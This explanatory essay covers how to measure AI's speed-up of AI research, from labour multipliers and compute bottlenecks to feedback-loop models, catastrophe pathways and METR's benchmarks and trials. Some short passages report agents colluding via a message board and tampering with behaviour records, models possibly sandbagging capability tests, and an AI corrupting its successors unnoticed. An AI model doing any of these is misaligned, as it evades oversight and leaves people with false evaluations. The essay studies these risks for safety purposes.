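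Greenblatt also considered measuring AI by the length of task it can do. AISafety.info describes one such scheme, by Richard Ngo, in which a "1-second AGI" can do most things that take a person a second. Greenblatt was not confident that length is the variable that matters, and he did not see how to measure these levels even in principle. METR has since measured time horizons on software tasks, which resolves much of his concern about measurement but not his doubt about whether length is the right variable.

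He objects to overall progress as a measure because it depends on much more than the AI. The same model will probably speed up progress more at a company with plenty of chips than at one that is short of them. People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about how much compute limits research, or how much progress comes from bigger data centres. The labour multiplier lets them set most of those disagreements aside.

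An AISafety.info editor trying to draft a paragraph about the labour multiplier struggled to explain why readers should care about it. The answer in the same discussion was that it helps people think concretely about how AI might progress, without mixing together everything that affects speed. That answer works well for designing safeguards but less well for estimating existential risk, because faster AI progress leaves people less time to respond, and labour is only one of the things that drive it.

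### From faster labour to faster progress

Greenblatt does offer a rough conversion. With a labour multiplier of 3, employees gain the equivalent of two extra units of speed on top of the original one. He guesses that waiting for compute removes a quarter of the gain, so software progress runs at 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 times its old speed. He takes software to be two-fifths of AI progress and leaves the other three-fifths unchanged:

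2/5 × (2 × 0.75 + 1) + 3/5 = 1.6

AI would improve 1.8 times as fast if compute removed none of the gain, and 1.4 times as fast if it removed half. He estimates that a labour multiplier of 10 would make AI improve 3.2 times as fast, which implies that compute removes about 39% of the gain. He compares this to tax brackets, because the compute bottleneck removes more of the gain from each doubling of labour than from the one before.

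He also calls the square root of the labour multiplier a reasonable starting guess for the speed of software progress, which gives much lower results. AI then improves 1.3 times as fast with a labour multiplier of 3, and 1.9 times as fast with a multiplier of 10. So a labour multiplier of 10 might more than triple the pace of progress or not quite double it, depending on which of the post's two rules of thumb one uses.

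Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) gives a best guess that a labour multiplier of 4 would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, though it considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached 4. The formula Kwa borrowed from the same author gives 4^0.55, or 2.1. The two figures agree if 2.1 is the speed of software progress and software accounts for about two-thirds of all progress. But Kwa compares the formula's results directly with Anthropic's statement about the overall pace of its progress. If the formula measures only software progress, doubling the overall pace would require a labour multiplier well above Kwa's 3.5.

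Greenblatt's post describes four levels of AI. The task lengths are guesses that he marked with three question marks each, except for TEDAI's.

| Level | How capable it seems | Task length | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour multiplier of 3 | Like a weak junior engineer at Google, but very fast, persistent and knowledgeable | 4 hours | 1.6× |
| Labour multiplier of 10 | Like a median engineer at a top AI company, though somewhat less reliable | 2 days | 3.2× |
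| TEDAI | Like a top human expert in virtually every field | Over a year | Very unclear, perhaps 15× |
| Very generally superhuman | Far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks | No estimate | No estimate |

The descriptions of how capable the AI would seem are the weakest part. A commenter expected AI with a labour multiplier of 3 to be smarter than described, because OpenAI's o3 already seemed about as smart as a junior Google hire at the 60th percentile. Full research automation also has no level of its own, which is a serious omission for existential safety. Greenblatt later wished he had included one, probably somewhat below TEDAI.

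### When researchers have to wait for chips

All these conversions depend on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Researchers with more time can choose experiments more carefully, or find ways to learn the same thing from smaller ones. But at some point they may need to train a large model to see whether an idea works, and the chips they have limit how fast they can do that.

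Economists represent this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. One common version gives the speed of software progress, S, compared with its speed before AI helped:

S = [a m^p + (1 − a)]^(1/p)

Here m is the labour multiplier, a is the weight of labour in research and 1 − a is the weight of compute, whose quantity stays fixed. p determines how easily labour replaces compute, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without more of the other. If it is exactly 1, p is zero and the formula becomes m^a, which Kwa used.

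If m = 10, a = 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.5, then p is −1 and S is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As m grows, 0.5/m shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so even an infinitely fast workforce would only double the speed of software progress.

| Labour multiplier | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 2.0 |

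Early experience may not show which of the three cases applies. At a labour multiplier of 3 (the top row), they are so close together that ordinary measurement errors could hide the difference. At 100, one is a mild improvement and another compresses thirty years of software progress into one. The ceiling also depends on the weight of labour, a. With an elasticity of 0.5, setting a to 0.8 raises the ceiling from 2 to 5.

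These speed-ups come from a given amount of AI help and don't include the further gains when better AI makes research faster still. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* similarly estimates how much automated research would speed up software progress even without a self-sustaining feedback loop.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the elasticity. The research group Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, knew of no good estimate for AI research and suggested looking at other parts of the economy, where inputs are often complements.

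Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what AI companies buy. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies responded by using far more compute per employee, as they would if compute could easily replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu therefore put the elasticity at 2.58, which would mean compute is not a serious bottleneck.

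But AI models were growing at the same time, so near-frontier experiments needed more and more chips. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

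Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had a ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024. They applied that ratio, one to three, to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this practically assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so the estimate of about zero could be badly wrong. One of their checks, which used different compute prices, cut the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, although they report that their conclusions survived every check. Whitfill has also pointed out that the elasticity may change as the industry grows. Progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out when the elasticity falls below 1.

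It would be a mistake to put the elasticity from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) into the formula above, even though it seems to support a bottleneck. The paper uses a value of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Tadepalli took the central value from GATE, Epoch's model of how AI could automate the economy, and did not estimate it from AI research. The elasticity also describes a different kind of substitution. The compute in Tadepalli's model runs AI systems that do the work of researchers, and Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments need.

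Another argument against a severe bottleneck is a thought experiment in Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine an AI company with the same total compute as a real one, but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect large numbers of automated researchers to make much more.

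The formula shows a gap in this argument. With a = 0.5, making researchers ten times slower cuts software progress to 43% of its normal speed if the elasticity is 2, but to 18% if it is 0.5. When the elasticity is lower, slowing researchers does more damage and speeding them up helps less. The argument therefore works only if today's companies are not already right at the point where extra labour stops being useful. That seems plausible, since being exactly there would be a strange coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt a very low ceiling rather than evidence for a high one.

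### The milestones of AI 2027 and its successor

Forecasters often attach multipliers to named milestones. The best-known set comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains these multipliers. Its "progress multiplier" covers only better algorithms, so in the terms used here it measures faster software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current progress comes from training compute. If so, a 25-fold speed-up in software would make AI as a whole improve about 13 times as fast. Their baseline is also later than Greenblatt's, since they compare with research that uses no AI from after 2024.

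In December 2025 AI Futures Project published a new model with revised milestones.

| AI 2027 milestone | What it requires | Speed of software progress | Nearest milestone in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder | 5× | Automated Coder: AI working alone codes as productively as the human coders would without AI |
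| Superhuman AI researcher | The same numbers and speed, with the skill of the best researcher at every part of the job | 25× | Same name, but it need not be faster or more numerous than people |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median | 250× | Same name and a similar gap |
| No equivalent | | | TED-AI: at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
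| Artificial superintelligence | A similar gap above the best professionals at every cognitive task | 2,000× | Same name and a similar gap |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much a superhuman coder would speed up AI research as a whole. They suppose that it makes coding about 100 times faster, but people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They then guess how much a company would gain from almost unlimited coding. It could give most of its chips to one team at a time, since each team could have its next experiment ready almost at once (1.5 to 3 times faster). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste compute (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one AI would share blind spots, which could reduce the gain (0.8 to 1). Multiplying these factors gives a research speedup of 5.8, and they settle on 5.

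Their results give reason to doubt this method. When they extended it to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave 417, which they thought was too high, so they relied on surveys of researchers that pointed to about 25. One step started from an informal poll about having a tenth of the usual compute. They adjusted the answer to 40% of normal speed, then calculated that a thirtieth of the compute would mean 22%, but their formula gives 26%. This error hardly matters because the 90% interval is so wide, from 8 to 139.

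They also point out that research could go more than ten times faster even if AI cannot speed up a task that takes a tenth of researchers' time. An AI might choose much better experiments, and then each one would teach more even if none of them ran any faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. Better judgement of this kind, often called research taste, is hard to represent in a formula in which AI only makes labour faster.

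The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste separately and calculates the speed-up from both and from the supply of compute, instead of assigning each milestone a fixed speed-up. With median settings, it moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About one of those five years came from including the compute that experiments need, which the earlier timelines model had left out. About two came from lowering the estimate of how much AI helps before it reaches the milestone, partly because the old model contained a bug and ignored the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Small changes in how forecasters model research can evidently move a date by years even when the milestone stays the same.

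Layoffs can distort the baseline in both groups of forecasts. If a company dismissed employees whom AI had made redundant, its research without AI would look slower, so its multiplier would rise even though the AI had not changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by using as their baseline the workforce they would expect if nobody had automated anything. Greenblatt's limit on AI spending helps a little, because a smaller payroll also lowers that limit.

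### Work that no employee would do

A commenter on Greenblatt's post found a harder problem with the original definition. Companies train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly on data that other AI systems have generated or graded. Suppose a company's employees could think twice as fast but could not use earlier AI to produce or grade this data. They might be unable to build an equally good model on the same budget, or might have to find a different method altogether. Under the original definition, the fairly ordinary model that generated the data would then have a labour multiplier above 2, which is plainly not what Greenblatt meant.

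He replied that he meant only work that employees might do or would typically do. Otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning would count as research labour, because a model's own attempts are AI-generated data. He admitted that this made the definition less precise. As a clearer alternative for the near future, he suggested measuring only how much more productive AI makes research engineers. Researchers could test that in uplift trials, which compare people's work with and without AI, though the measure would become less meaningful as AI took over other parts of research.

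Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar exclusion. Their imaginary company without AI research assistants may still use AI in a "static role", such as generating training data by an existing method, but may not use it to improve the method. They concede that their rules are inelegant. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that AI also changes what work a company chooses to do. Even very fast employees would not write as much code by hand as ordinary employees produce with AI, because they would have better uses for their time. Speeding up the employees by any single factor therefore would not exactly reproduce what the company does with AI.

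The original commenter noted that the narrower definition can also fail in the opposite direction. An AI might be mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other models that it sets off very rapid progress, even while its labour multiplier stays below 2. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term and considered the amended definition reasonable for now.

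The discussion also produced a two-part test that would cover such a case. An AI would qualify if it doubled the labour that people would typically do, or if it made overall AI progress more than 1.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's earlier arithmetic, doubling labour speeds up overall progress only about 1.3 times, so the second condition would mainly matter for AI that contributes in unusual ways. But that condition makes the test depend on compute again, which he had wanted to avoid. The proposal also left open whether the faster progress had to come from AI, and if it did not, a company could pass the test by building an enormous data centre.

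## How faster AI research could lead to catastrophe

Research speed makes sense as a threshold for existential risk only if safety work, laws or public understanding would fall behind AI. If they all sped up by the same factor as AI, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic that faster AI research could lead to catastrophe. In the chain of events that he and later writers describe, AI speeds up AI research, so dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, while safety work and institutions lag behind. People do less of the research and understand less of it, which makes faults harder to catch. The leading developer pulls so far ahead that nobody else can restrain it. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

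### Capabilities and safeguards

The best-supported claim is that AI already does a substantial share of AI research. It is less clear how much faster AI is improving as a result. If the speed-up becomes large, new capabilities would arrive much sooner. Davidson cited an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Ten years of that progress in one year would cut it by a factor of about 10,000. He compared this to going from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, almost to GPT-4, but starting with an AI that could already do all the work of an AI company's researchers. He considered a tenfold speed-up a real possibility, but didn't predict it.

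In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects faster AI progress to outpace technical safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital, defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

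Faster progress also makes each new model a bigger step. If a developer releases a model every four months and AI improves at three times its old speed, each release brings what used to be a year of progress. Ord warns that society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

Institutions would probably lag behind faster AI research, because legislatures and vaccine factories are slow and AI can speed them up only so much. It is less clear that safety research would lag. In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues treat it as an open question whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. AI systems working alone have already found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. The outcome depends largely on how a company divides its AI labour between capabilities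 and safety, which is why Davidson wanted companies to commit to using much of it to reduce risk.

### Understanding and control

The worst result of falling human understanding would be an AI that corrupts its successors without anybody noticing, a scenario both Ord and Davidson describe. Every later generation could then be untrustworthy, and the people in charge might not find out until the models were too powerful to correct. Of all the steps in the chain, this one leads most directly to a permanent loss of human control.

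The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that oversight can fail. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their behaviour. But the agents were taking tests rather than building a successor, and the same thing could have happened at a company whose research had not sped up.

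Evidence about human understanding is much harder to find. Bodkin and colleagues point out that one proposed test of oversight measures whether a company's monitoring systems would catch an AI sabotaging research, which shows little about whether the people involved still understand the work. Companies could also check how much human review past defects had received, but that would reveal a loss of attention only after it had done damage. Understanding plausibly falls as automation rises, but the claim that an AI would corrupt its successors is still conjecture.

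### The leading developer

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both companies go through the same acceleration six months apart, and the leader is improving its AI at ten times today's pace, its lead could approach five years of progress at today's pace. Ord thinks that such widening gaps would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Davidson also worried that a company can roughly estimate how many chips a competitor has but cannot easily tell how fast the competitor's software is improving. A cautious company might refuse to slow down because it suspects that a reckless one is about to get far ahead. Chan and colleagues extend the argument to governments, which might threaten or attack a rival before its lead becomes decisive.

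This part of the chain is open to doubt because ideas leak, other companies copy them, and even a vastly better AI would still have to wait for experiments, factories and supply chains. Concentrated power is also not automatically an existential catastrophe in the sense used here, because a small group of people ruling everyone else would still be a kind of human control. The stronger connection to existential risk is that competition discourages caution, and outsiders may be unable to stop a leader who is making a terrible mistake.

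### The feedback loop

All of this could happen after a single, lasting increase in research speed. Each improvement in AI might also make the next one come faster, which would be more alarming.

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let L be the amount of research labour. A common model, borrowed from the economics of technology, is:

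growth rate of A = c × L^k × A^(−b)

The constant c is fixed, and k describes how much extra labour helps. If k is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent b describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If b is 0.5 and labour stays the same, growth falls by about 29% each time A doubles.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, L grows in proportion to A, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(k − b), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(k − b). The ratio r = k/b is called the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate if it is exactly 1.

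The table uses b = 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling after full research automation takes six months.

| r | k | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 84 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 60 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 45 months | 3 months |

The three cases differ greatly in the long run. With r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite after about seven and a half years, so the model must stop being accurate before then. But the total time needed for the first ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, differs by less than a factor of two across the three cases.

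The initial speed can matter much more. If full automation immediately made research ten times faster, the first doubling would take 18 days, and even with r = 0.8 the first ten doublings would take a little over eight months. This would be a fizzle, because progress would slow throughout, but for most of a decade it would still be far more dangerous than the gradual explosion in the bottom row.

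Such a jump is conceivable because there could be very many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That would be enough for 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models, which may be badly wrong at first.

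Ord points out that the formula leaves out the time needed to go round the loop once. If building each new generation of AI always takes three months, A cannot become infinite in a finite time, however big each improvement is, though it could still grow faster than any exponential. Developers could use some of their gains to shorten the loop, for example by training a slightly weaker model in a third of the time.

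### Estimates of r

The main early attempt to estimate r is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They can therefore estimate it from human research, long before AI takes over that work.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
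|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last estimate is very rough. It comes from dividing a median improvement in algorithms of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

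Eth and Davidson then make three adjustments. Most of the data cover training efficiency, so they suggest that counting other software gains that multiply with it, such as better tools for finished models, could as much as double r. New capabilities might double it again, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But the data come from years when researchers had more and more compute, and progress might have been slower without it. Adjusting for fixed hardware lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. They still lean towards an explosion if nobody prevents it, but they aren't confident. Each adjustment is about as large as the difference between a fizzle and an explosion, so their final range depends as much on judgement as on data.

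Newer estimates have not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues report work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that gives central values of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI, but the 90% interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). Averaging the three areas gives k = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the last. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months.

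A k of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that duplicated work keeps k at 1 or below. Setting k to 1 while keeping the same r lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still little time to pass a law.

Tadepalli also objects to treating AI progress as a single quantity. In the simple model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, so enough first-year computer science students would do better work than the inventor of GPT. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, research is held up by the tasks that people still have to do, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and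 more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, both values exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and describe past AI development. It is better evidence that nobody knows whether both values exceed 1.

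### Lossy self-improvement

Some people who work closely with language models doubt that AI self-improvement will lead to runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects AI, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to its own development. But runaway progress also requires each generation to bring bigger improvements than the last, without friction building up. Lambert expects that adding more agents and chips will produce increasing repetition and waste, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

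One of his arguments is the "complexity brake", an idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It holds that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, much as patents per person peaked in the nineteenth century. This is true of many fields, but the model already includes it as b. In an example from Davidson's talk, one AI needs three months to write the three papers that double its efficiency. The next doubling takes four papers because ideas are getting harder to find, but there are now two AIs, so they finish in two months. Falling output per researcher therefore doesn't mean that progress will slow when the number of researchers is growing so quickly.

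Lambert's argument about narrowness is better. AI agents are good at improving one measurable quantity, such as a language model's error in predicting text. But a lower error doesn't guarantee that people will find the language model more useful, and the best researchers also get many ideas to work together. An AI might therefore get much better at the measurable parts of research without getting much better at building its successor. In terms of the model, L would grow more slowly than A.

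The evidence on this is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, at least in some situations. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Lambert could be right about today's agents, but his view may no longer hold by 2028.

A related objection is that AI companies may need more and more automation simply to maintain their present pace. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. Suppose progress has been steady only because of that growth, and the company now stops hiring. AI would have to supply the equivalent of 2.3 times as much labour after one year, 5.3 times after two and 12 times after three, just to keep progress from slowing. Greenblatt's labour multiplier could rise a good deal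 in those years without any acceleration. (It would not have to rise quite as far as these figures, because making people faster helps more than hiring extra ones.)

So a labour multiplier of 3 or 5 does not prove that progress has sped up. Acceleration starts later than the multiplier suggests, but this does not show that the loop will die out, because r already accounts for research getting harder.

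Even if Lambert is right about the loop, the risk remains. He expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. A capability index could rise by the same number of points every year while the efficiency of the software kept doubling.

### Whether any multiplier is special

The model's behavior does change qualitatively at r = 1, but r is not a speed multiplier. Two companies could both be improving AI at three times the old speed, one with r = 0.8 and the other with r = 1.2. An observer could not distinguish them by measuring their current speed or, because the measurements are noisy, by tracking how that speed changes over the first several doublings.

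For a given r, most of the dangers in the chain grow steadily with speed. At twice the old pace, for example, regulators have half as long to respond to each advance. The argument gives no reason to single out a particular multiple, such as 2, 3 or 10. In 2023, Davidson proposed that a company without adequate protections should stop once AI had doubled the pace of software progress, meaning that three years' worth of progress at the 2020–2023 rate had taken less than 18 months. Two years later, Eth and Davidson used five times the recent pace as their example of a threshold. Both thresholds are reasonable, but neither comes from a calculation showing that risk jumps there.

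Even if risk rises smoothly with the multiplier, it can rise quickly over time, because the multiplier may increase sharply near full automation. If people have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the job can go at most ten times faster. If people have to do only a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundred times. Davidson therefore wanted a second warning sign, AI that can complete a wide range of difficult research tasks by itself, in case a new model took the speed-up from small to enormous before anyone had measured the change.

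It is sensible to base the number on the slowest safeguard. Suppose a company needs six months to test a model, correct its faults and have outsiders check the result, and it decides that its AI should never advance by more than a year's worth of progress at the old speed in that time. Its research can then go at most twice as fast as before, which is a progress multiplier of 2. If it can do the same work properly in three months, the limit rises to 4. Davidson's proposal for "speed limits" follows the same logic. Each company would have to state how fast it could safely go with its current protections, and could raise that figure only as they improved.

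## Measuring the speed-up from tasks, trials and surveys

To obey a speed limit like Davidson's, a company has to know how much AI is speeding up its research. Nobody can run the same company twice, once with AI and once without, so researchers estimate the speed-up indirectly. They give AI models research tasks, time people working with and without AI, ask staff how much it helps, or look for signs of automation in company records. Converting any of these results into a labour multiplier takes a good deal of guesswork.

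### How METR measures time horizons

Most benchmarks report the percentage of problems that a model solves. That becomes uninformative once the best models solve nearly everything, and it is hard to relate to a working day. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task instead. Skilled people do each task while METR times them, and then models attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

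chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and s sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 27 hours and s is 1, it has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person just under 7 hours. Both t and h are measured in the time a person takes, and the model itself may work for only a few minutes.

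The estimates have become much less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. The model also solved almost every task, which leaves little evidence of where it would start to fail. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took contractors eight hours or less.

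The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, probably because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. At the shorter doubling time, the horizon grows 17-fold in a year instead of 10-fold.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November, which include new and harder tasks. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

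According to the same post, capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is the amount of skilled work required. Having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, and a better model may be out by the time they finish. Another reason is that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Once a model does a task better than the person did, the time the person took is a poor measure of the model's ability.

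METR's progress report raises the more worrying possibility that capable models deliberately hold back in tests. METR's *Notes*, a collection of shorter research updates, report that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests. A model that could do this and deliberately held back on capability tests would get a time horizon that was too low, so a threshold meant to warn of danger could fail to do so.

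### How realistic the tasks are

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often post the graph online as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. They assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work, but there are several reasons to doubt that it fully does.

Work can pass automatic scoring even if an employer would reject it. In March 2026 METR examined AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR notes that agents might do better with some human feedback, which they would get in a real job.

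Many research tasks also have no automatic test. METR included some of these in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, connects these weaknesses to reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

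In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. So models with similar scores on an index that combines many benchmarks can differ greatly in how well they do useful work.

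The largest claimed gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the task lengths predicted from the models' capability-index scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The predicted lengths are extrapolations rather than horizons METR measured directly. Employees also don't give AI a random sample of their work, and may well give it the jobs they are stuck on. The direction of the gap fits the other evidence, but its size could easily be wrong by a lot.

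Even a perfectly realistic time horizon would not measure the speed-up. Suppose a task takes a researcher 27 hours and an AI succeeds at it half the time. The researcher checks the result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task by hand.

| Time needed to check the AI's work | Average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (a computer checks it) | 13.5 hours | 2.0× |
| 3 hours | 16.5 hours | 1.6× |
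| 10 hours | 23.5 hours | 1.1× |

The speed-up depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work, which the time horizon doesn't measure. If checking takes no time, the researcher can let the AI try again until it succeeds, which makes the speed-up far larger. But if checking is slow, even a model with a long time horizon may barely help. Checking time varies enormously between tasks such as making a program run faster and deciding whether an idea is promising.

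METR doesn't treat strong results on checkable tasks as proof that a model can automate AI research. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based the first judgement on its own tests, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

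### METR's trials with experienced developers

An uplift trial times people at their real work, which avoids the problem of converting task scores. METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. In it, 16 developers from major open-source projects submitted 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task.

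Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI made them about 20% faster, an error Kwa attributes partly to their inexperience with the tools. Because the interval comes close to zero, the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but strong evidence that they were not 20% faster. The slowdown result is out of date because the models have improved so much. The mistaken belief matters more today, since surveys still depend on people judging their own speed.

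In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, AI made the returning developers 1.2 times as fast and the new ones 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include no effect.

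But METR does not take this result at face value, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

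Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each, with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and 38 with it, so AI makes the developer about 1.5 times as fast. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, METR measures no speed-up. The bias gets worse as AI improves, because there are more tasks that developers don't want to do by hand.

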